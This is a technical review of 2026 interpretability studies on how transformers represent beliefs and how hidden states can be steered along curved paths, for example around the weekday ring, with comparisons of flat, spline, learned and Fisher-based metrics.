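A joint belief about many things could need a very large number of dimensions. Five independent processes with three states each have 243 joint states, so a joint belief has 242 free numbers, while separate beliefs about each process need only two each, or ten in total. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, trained transformers on five such processes, with each of 432 tokens encoding one output from every process. Nothing in the data marked the five parts. After training, 11 dimensions held 95 percent of the variance in the hidden states, whereas the joint belief was predicted to need 135. The main models had only 120 dimensions, too few for the joint belief, but models with 480 gave similar results.

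A simple explanation is that the output layer needs only the sum of five separate contributions. The probability of a combined token is the product of five probabilities, and a transformer multiplies probabilities by adding scores. A joint belief would therefore not improve the prediction.

The researchers also replaced some tokens with random ones, which makes the ideal beliefs about the five processes depend on one another. The models still went through a stage with about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. When the noise was strong, the models later added dimensions and recovered some of the lost accuracy. Shai and colleagues see this as a built-in preference for separate beliefs, though these may simply be easier to learn first.

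Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, studied processes that respond to each other's tokens and added the intervention missing from earlier work. In a model trained on two such processes, a linear fit recovered the beliefs about both with an R² of at least 0.992. They then replaced the belief about one process with the belief from a different token sequence, leaving the belief about the other process unchanged. The model's next-token probabilities moved about 98 percent of the way from what they would have been if the edit had no effect to the Bayesian prediction for the edited beliefs.

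This is much stronger evidence than a linear fit, because it shows that the output depends on the fitted directions in the way the theory predicts. But it concerns only the next token. In Piotrowski and colleagues' account, each position computes its own sum over the earlier tokens, so an edited belief might not carry over to later positions. Checking the predictions several tokens after the edit would show whether it does. Ehrlich and colleagues report that they could steer the models effectively for only some of the processes they tried.

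### Looking for beliefs in text

Nobody knows the hidden states behind ordinary text, so the ideal beliefs can't be calculated. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) therefore added a known hidden state. While Google's Gemma 2 2B wrote text, Jerpelea pushed its activations along one of eight unrelated directions from a sparse autoencoder, and the choice of direction was the hidden state. At each token, the process kept the same direction with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to one of its two neighbours on a ring of the eight.

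Jerpelea then trained a new model with 110 million weights on about 102 million tokens of this text. An ideal observer with access to Gemma's probabilities could name the active direction 76 percent of the time. A linear fit to the new model's hidden states was right 58 percent of the time and explained 49 percent of the variance in the ideal observer's beliefs. The fit explained 41 percent for a control model trained on text in which the direction jumped to any of the other seven. The two models did equally well on the part of each text before the first jump, where knowing the ring doesn't help. The 8-point difference therefore probably reflects knowledge of the ring, while most of the fit comes from recognizing the effects of each direction.

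The average hidden states for the eight directions also formed a ring in a PCA plot, but Jerpelea found that this plot was flawed because the hidden states just after a jump still contain traces of the previous direction, which is always a neighbour. With only the text before the first jump, the ring disappeared from the plot. A circle fitted in the correct order still explained 38 percent of the variance, more than any of the other 2,519 possible orders. The average over all orders is 29 percent for any eight points, so the ring is a real but modest part of the arrangement. This is some experimental evidence that the statistics of a text can arrange concepts in a circle, as they seem to do for the months.

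In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched Gemma 2 9B for triangles and tetrahedra without knowing what beliefs to expect, and found 13 groups of features. If a group encodes a belief, a point's position within the triangle or tetrahedron should predict the next token better than any single feature does. Five groups passed this test, either for points near the corners or for points in the interior, while none of the three groups of randomly chosen features passed, according to the table of results. But a position in a triangle consists of two independent numbers, so it has an advantage over one feature even if it encodes no belief. Comparing it with the best pair of features would be fairer.

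Only one group both passed and could be steered better than the random groups, scoring 0.42 compared with at most 0.36 for the random groups. Its corners seem to stand for first, second and third person. But it passed only near the corners. In the interior, where the model would be uncertain and a belief should matter most, it did worse than a single feature. Levinson calls the results preliminary.

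### Curves for the mean and spread of numbers

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave a pretrained model, Llama 3.2 1B, long lists of whole numbers from 0 to 999, drawn from a Gaussian (a bell curve) with a hidden mean and spread that they chose. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number roughly matched the Gaussian. The hidden states for means from 300 to 700 lay along a smooth curve, and those for spreads from 20 to 200 lay along another. Together, the mean and spread specify positions on a surface. The list has no hidden order, so a good prediction of the next number contains nearly all the information needed to predict later ones. Unlike the two-bit process, this experiment therefore can't separate a belief from a prediction.

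When the mean jumped from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers, Llama's predicted mean followed quickly. Its predicted spread widened, then took about 300 numbers to settle. The paper compares this with an ideal observer who assumes all the numbers come from one Gaussian. After 300 new numbers, that observer would still expect a mean of 392 and a spread of 196. Llama adapted much faster, but this doesn't make it less Bayesian, because an observer who allowed for sudden changes would adapt quickly too.

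The researchers intervened by moving last-layer hidden states from a mean of 300 toward a mean of 700. Moving them along a straight line made the predicted spread much too large by the time the mean reached 500. Moving them along a curve fitted through the average hidden states for the intermediate means kept the spread close to 100. A path based on a family of probes, each trained to detect a particular mean, also kept the spread steady, but only for means between about 300 and 500.

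The need for a curve is surprising for a Gaussian. With mean μ and spread σ, the log-probability of a number x is

xμ/σ² − x²/(2σ²)

plus a term that is the same for every x. If σ stays fixed, this changes linearly with μ. Averaging the scores for means of 300 and 700 would therefore give exactly the right scores for a mean of 500, with the same spread. The straight line must fail because Llama's scores aren't exactly Gaussian. They may be inaccurate for numbers far from the mean, which are so rare that errors there cost little in training.

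Sarfati and colleagues also tried to build the whole surface from its two curves. Starting from a mean of 500 and a spread of 100, they added the change along one curve for a new mean and the change along the other for a new spread. The result didn't match the real surface, and they suggest that the two quantities interact. They must, because in the formula the effect of μ depends on σ². Applied to exact Gaussian scores, this method for a mean of 600 and a spread of 50 gives the right spread but a mean of only 525. The sum would therefore fail even if the surface were perfectly flat. A fairer test would use μ/σ² and 1/σ² as the two quantities, since exact Gaussian scores are a simple sum of those.

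## Steering along curved paths between concepts

Sarfati and colleagues had to move Llama's hidden state along a curve to shift its estimate of a mean without distorting the spread. The choice between a straight and a curved path arises for any concept whose hidden states lie on a curve. Suppose we want to move a hidden state from "Monday" to "Thursday". Most steering methods add a multiple of a fixed vector, so the state travels in a straight line. If the weekdays lie on a circle, that line cuts through the interior, where the model's own hidden states may never lie. Steering around the circle instead takes the state through Tuesday and Wednesday.

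On a circle of radius 1 with seven evenly spaced days, the straight line from Monday to Thursday has length 1.95, and the route along the circle has length 2.69, which is 38 percent longer. The difference is only 3 percent between neighbouring days, so the choice of route matters mainly for days that are far apart.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compare such routes in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* and describe each as the shortest path under a different metric.

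### Three ways to measure a step

Under the flat metric, the shortest path is the straight line. The other two metrics vary from place to place.

A density metric makes steps expensive where real hidden states are rare. If ρ(h) is the density of real hidden states around h, and α and β are positive constants, a step of ordinary length s has the length

s / √(αρ(h) + β)

In the weekday example, the route around the circle becomes the shorter one when distance in the interior is weighted more than about 1.38 times as heavily as distance on the circle.

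A pullback metric measures a step by what it does to the output. Let F be the function that the remaining layers compute, from the hidden state to the output probabilities, and let J be its Jacobian. A small step δ in the hidden state changes the output by Jδ. If M is the metric on outputs, the squared length of that change is (Jδ)ᵀM(Jδ), which equals δᵀ(JᵀMJ)δ. The metric on hidden states is therefore

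G = JᵀMJ

Many directions in the hidden state barely affect the output, so G gives them almost zero length. To prevent this, Wurgaft and colleagues add a small multiple of the identity matrix to G.

For example, suppose that a hidden state has two coordinates (x, y), that the output is (x, y + x²), and that M is the identity. Then

J = [1, 0; 2x, 1] and G = [1 + 4x², 2x; 2x, 1]

where a semicolon separates the rows. We want to get from (−1, 0) to (1, 0). The outputs at these two points are (−1, 1) and (1, 1), so the shortest path between the outputs keeps the second coordinate at 1. This requires y = 1 − x², an arch that passes through (0, 1). Under G the arch has length 2. The straight line along y = 0 sends the output along a parabola, which makes its length 2.96. Under the flat metric these two lengths are swapped. The path bends because J changes with x. If F were linear, J and G would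 be constant and the shortest path would be straight.

### Days, months, letters and ages

Wurgaft and colleagues tested these ideas in Llama 3.1 8B with questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They recorded the last token's hidden state after layer 28 of 32 and averaged it over all questions with the same correct answer. They reduced these averages to 64 principal components and fitted a cubic spline, a smooth curve, through the resulting points in order. They fitted another curve to the model's output probabilities.

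They compared outputs using the Hellinger distance, which is the ordinary distance between the square roots of their probabilities, divided by √2. For small changes, its square is about a quarter of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

For each pair of answers, they moved the hidden state through 50 points from one answer's average to the other's. On the curved route, probability passed steadily from one day to the next. On the straight route, it jumped from the first day to the last, which they call "teleportation". Near the middle of the straight route, it sometimes went to unrelated words. They scored each route by adding up how far its outputs lay from the curve of natural outputs, so a lower score is better.

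They also worked in the other direction, choosing points along the curve of natural outputs and searching for hidden states that would produce them. The search started from the straight line. They then measured how well the resulting path matched the curve through the real hidden states, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

| Task | Distance from natural outputs, straight | Distance from natural outputs, curved | Match with the curve, straight line | Match with the curve, output-based path |
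|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.77 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 | 0.23 | 0.78 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 | 0.24 | 0.47 |

The curved route stayed about 2.8 times closer to natural outputs than the straight one. The output-based paths bent toward the curve in every task, though only partly for ages. For months, letters and ages, the search for these paths also penalized changes in the length of the hidden state. On a circle, this penalty alone pushes a path away from the straight line, although the penalty was small here. The weekday search had no such penalty, so it provides the clearest evidence that the output-based path and the curve agree.

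Some of the difference between the two routes could come from how much of the hidden state the researchers overwrote. On the curved route, they replaced only the 64 principal components and kept the rest of the prompt's hidden state, while on the straight route they replaced all 4,096 coordinates.

The curve also has an advantage unrelated to its curvature. From age 36 to age 91, it passes through the average hidden state for each of the 54 ages in between, and these states should produce fairly natural outputs. A chain of straight segments between neighbouring ages would pass through the same states. If steering along that chain worked equally well, the benefit would come from passing through the ages in order, and the smoothness of the curve would add nothing.

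Wurgaft and colleagues also report that distances along the two curves are almost proportional, with correlations of 0.89 for months and at least 0.99 for the other tasks. Much of this agreement follows from the points being in the same order on both curves. If the steps between 91 ages had random, unrelated lengths on the two curves, with a spread of half the average length, the distances would still correlate at about 0.98. Straight-line distances between hidden states correlate less well with distances along the output curve, from 0.89 for weekdays down to 0.36 for ages. But they should be compared with straight-line distances between outputs, which also level off as ages get further apart, because the outputs for age 30 barely overlap with those for either 50 or 90.

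The method extends to two dimensions. The researchers gave the model random walks on a 5-by-5 grid of arbitrary words, similar to the grid Hosseini and colleagues used, and fitted a curved sheet to the hidden states. Moving along one direction of the sheet changed the predicted row while barely changing the column, and moving along the other did the reverse. With straight-line steering, the predictions again jumped between the endpoints.

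### The shortest path between outputs skips Tuesday

The output metric itself does not favour passing through the days in order. If the model is certain of its answer each time, then in square-root coordinates Monday is (1, 0, 0), Tuesday is (0, 1, 0) and Wednesday is (0, 0, 1). Valid outputs lie on a sphere of radius 1. The direct arc from Monday to Wednesday covers 90 degrees, while the route through Tuesday covers 180. Halfway along the direct arc, the model gives Monday and Wednesday a probability of one half each and Tuesday none. The shortest path between these outputs is therefore the jump from Monday to Wednesday that Wurgaft and colleagues want to avoid.

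They obtain the ordered route by requiring the outputs to stay on the curve of natural outputs. An experiment of theirs with a small video model shows how much depends on this requirement. Without it, the path that they recovered left the curve of real hidden states, and it moved back as they strengthened the requirement. (The return was nearly built in, since they calculated the video model's "output" from the distances between its hidden state and points on that curve.)

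The agreement in the table is still informative, because many different hidden states could produce the same probabilities, yet the search ended up near those the model uses for the answers in between. This supports the fairly modest claim that natural intermediate outputs come from hidden states close to natural ones, but it doesn't show that the points between two days represent anything.

### Seven spokes

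Gupta and colleagues tested that further claim. They built the weekday ring with the same kind of spline but steered at layer 2, at the day's own token, in sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." When they moved the hidden state around the ring at a constant speed, the output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly in between. At layer 28 the response was much smoother, as Wurgaft and colleagues had found. Gupta and colleagues attribute the smoothness to the small number of remaining layers, which turn changes in the hidden state fairly directly into changes in the scores.

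They then measured how sensitive the layer 28 state at the end of the sentence was to small changes in the layer 2 state at the day. Their measure was the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which doesn't favour any direction. Earlier work had found that models respond weakly to small changes around hidden states that occur in practice and more strongly elsewhere. The sensitivity had seven minima, one at each day, and these regions of low sensitivity extended outward from the ring like the spokes of a wheel.

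The size of the effect depends heavily on the direction of the push. The table shows how much more sensitive the model is at points between the days than at the days themselves.

| Model | All directions (Frobenius norm) | Along the ring | Random direction off the ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.12 | 3.71 | 1.09 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.30 | 6.68 | 1.25 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.01 | 1.34 | 1.00 |

Sensitivity along the ring is the length a pullback metric gives to a step along it, if we treat the layer 28 state as the output. By that measure, Llama's ring consists of seven short stretches around the days and seven long ones between them. The 12 percent difference in the overall norm is much weaker evidence for separate states, and GPT-2 XL shows almost none.

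A more direct test of the gaps is to look for something they could represent. Engels and colleagues had reported that phrases such as "early morning" shift a day's representation toward a neighbouring day, so the position between two days might encode the time of day. Gupta and colleagues found shifts of at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. They also steered the model on sentences like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the representation halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by about a minute at most. Moving it equally far along a direction that lies off the ring and separates early from late times changed the prediction by one to two hours.

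The gaps might instead represent uncertainty about the day. In sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", greater uncertainty moved the hidden state from one day's position towards the centre of the ring. At an even split, the state was 21 to 27 percent closer to the centre than when the day was certain, and its angle stayed close to that of one of the two days. For neighbouring days, though, the two groups of states were too close together to separate cleanly. Wurgaft and colleagues found a related pattern in Llama 3.1 70B. When they asked the model for days further ahead, the hidden states formed separate circles, and the answers were more uncertain on some circles than on others. In both studies, uncertainty mostly affected which circle a state was on or how far it was from the centre, and had much less effect on its position around the ring.

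Finally, Gupta and colleagues collected 49,678 excerpts of web text that end in the name of a day. The hidden states for each day were widely scattered, but most of the scatter came from the preceding text, which shifted all seven days together. After they removed this common shift, the states formed seven clusters. This is their least surprising result, because they read the hidden state at the token that names the day, where a state halfway between Monday and Tuesday would be unlikely.

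According to the paper, it isn't yet clear that low sensitivity reliably identifies states that occur in practice, and the high sensitivity between days might be specific to the spline rather than common to every path between them. The scores for the names of the days contribute much of the pattern, although part of it remains without them. The concept studied also has only seven values, which makes separate states especially likely, and continuous concepts such as colour are left for later work. A curve for ages or character counts could therefore still have meaningful points throughout. For weekdays, the evidence favours treating the ring as seven places in a convenient order. Steering around it near the output can still work well, because the probabilities can change smoothly even if the points in between have no meaning.

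### Learning the metric from outputs

Fitting a spline requires the analyst to know the correct answer to each prompt, the order of the answers, and whether they form a loop. In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, published the same month as Wurgaft and colleagues' method, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) try to do without this information. The analyst supplies only a list of possible answers. They train a small encoder network to turn each hidden state into a shorter list of numbers, so that the ordinary distance between two of these lists matches the Hellinger distance between the model's outputs. The learned metric is JᵀJ plus a small multiple of the identity, where J is now the encoder's Jacobian. A search then adjusts the points of a path between two states to minimize its length under this metric.

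For the weekday concepts, the researchers also computed the pullback metric exactly, by differentiating through the model's last layers. This took about 3 minutes per pair of days on one processor, compared with 30 seconds for the learned metric. The paths found with the two metrics were on average only 0.2 percent of the endpoint distance apart. But both searches started from the straight line, so the paths would agree just as closely if neither had moved far from it.

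The next table gives the distance from natural outputs in their experiments. They used the same four tasks as Wurgaft and colleagues, but their scores are on a different scale.

| Task | Straight line | Spline | Learned metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.0085 |
| Months | 0.112 | 0.115 | 0.046 |
| Letters | 0.026 | 0.023 | 0.035 |
| Ages | 0.188 | 0.208 | 0.531 |

The learned metric did 12 times better than the straight line on weekdays and 2.4 times better on months, but worse on letters and ages. The spline had almost no advantage over the straight line anywhere, which conflicts with the earlier result. In these experiments, the spline and the straight line both replaced only the 64 principal components, so the spline's earlier advantage may have come from the two routes replacing different parts of the hidden state. The evidence isn't conclusive, because neither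 route had much effect on the model here. On weekdays, the model's top prediction was the name of a day at only 4 to 5 percent of the points along either route.

The learned path has the opposite problem, since it replaces all 4,096 coordinates while the other methods replace 64 components. Oozeer and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unequal, and their results suggest that replacing more coordinates explains much of the gain. When they trained a range of encoders on the 64 components alone, none steered the model better than the straight line on weekdays and months.

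They also report that the learned path gives the target up to 5.7 times as much probability at its endpoint. The route can't be the cause of this increase, because every route between two states ends at the same state, which is why the straight line and the spline have identical endpoint scores. The authors list the missing baseline, a straight line that replaces the whole hidden state, as a next step.

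They don't explain why the method does worse with more possible answers. One plausible reason is the shortcut between outputs described above. The Hellinger distance doesn't favour the ages between 36 and 91, and the learned path visited only 14 percent of them, compared with 95 percent for the spline. Skipping them hurts performance when each output is sharply peaked, because a mixture of two peaks doesn't resemble any natural output. At the endpoints, the model gave the target a probability of 0.785 for ages, compared with 0.20 for weekdays, where the outputs were spread out and a mixture would look less strange.

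### Taking the metric from the model

The pullback metric can also be written down without fitting anything. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, use

G = JᵀHJ

where J is the Jacobian from the hidden state to the final layer. H is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, with each token weighted by its current probability, and statisticians call it the Fisher information. For a small step δ, the KL divergence between the old and new predictions is about ½δᵀGδ. Because H depends on the current prediction, this metric varies from place to place, unlike the constant one in *Curved Inference*.

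Their goal is different from moving between two given states. They want to raise the score of one concept, such as the past tense, and disturb the rest of the prediction as little as possible. Let q be the direction in which the concept's score rises fastest under the flat metric. Among all small steps that raise the score by ρ, the one with the lowest KL divergence is

δ = ρ G⁻¹q / (qᵀG⁻¹q)

Suppose G is diagonal with entries 9 and 1, and q is (1, 1), so both coordinates raise the score equally but the first disturbs the prediction nine times as much. To raise the score by 1, the smallest step under the flat metric is (0.5, 0.5), which disturbs the prediction by 1.25. The formula gives (0.1, 0.9), which disturbs it by 0.45. In real models G is far more uneven than this, and in GPT-2 Small its effective rank is only 2 to 17 percent of the 768 dimensions.

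For larger changes, Wang and colleagues take many small steps and recompute the direction after each one. They tested the method on three changes of verb ending, such as "run" to "running", steering the concept's probability to 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. They compared methods by the KL divergence among all the other tokens. The table shows how many times larger this divergence was, at the median, with other methods than with theirs. It covers all the tested layers of GPT-2 Small and the early and middle layers of the two larger models.

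| Compared with | GPT-2 Small | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five published methods (lowest to highest) | 1.42–6.52 | 2.20–3.50 | 1.77–3.61 |
| Whichever of them did best in each case | 1.25 | 1.64 | 1.49 |
| Their own procedure with a flat metric | 1.30 | 1.79 | 2.45 |

The last row is the cleanest comparison in these steering studies because only the metric changes. It suggests that a flat metric causes 1.3 to 2.5 times as much unwanted change. The results cover only cases where both methods reached the target, and the researchers had to approximate G in the larger models. Three verb endings are also a narrow sample of what people want to steer. Refusal or sycophancy would be a harder test because no short list of word pairs defines either one.

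The pullback metric no longer had a significant advantage over the flat metric about three quarters of the way through the two larger models. Wang and colleagues had expected the advantage to shrink there because G is less uneven in those layers. Layer 28 of Llama, where the other two steering methods operate, is therefore a poor place to look for a benefit from the pullback metric. The smooth response is also least informative about the weekday ring at that layer. For both reasons, experiments at earlier layers would be more useful.

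### In what sense these paths are geodesics

Of the three methods, only that of Oozeer and colleagues searches for the shortest path between two given hidden states, so its result is an approximate geodesic of the learned metric. On the one-dimensional curves of Wurgaft and colleagues, the route between two points is the shortest only because there is no other, except the other way around a loop, so the substantive choice is which curve to use. On their two-dimensional sheets, they move in a straight line in the grid's coordinates, which needn't be the shortest route on a curved surface, just as the line due east from New York to Madrid on a wall map isn't the shortest route on the globe. The steps in *FishBack* follow the steepest increase in the concept's score, where a step's size is measured by its effect on the prediction. The resulting path generally isn't the shortest one to its endpoint.

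The researchers compute each point on these paths and write it into a separate run of the model, always at the same layer. The model does not follow these paths on its own. For example, reading "Monday" in ordinary text does not move its hidden state through Tuesday to Thursday. These experiments therefore do not support the claim that a token follows a geodesic from layer to layer, however well the steering works.

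The pullback metrics also cannot simply be applied to that claim. They compare hidden states by the outputs that the remaining layers produce from them. In an undisturbed run, the token's hidden states at every layer lead to the same output, so its path across layers has zero length under these metrics.
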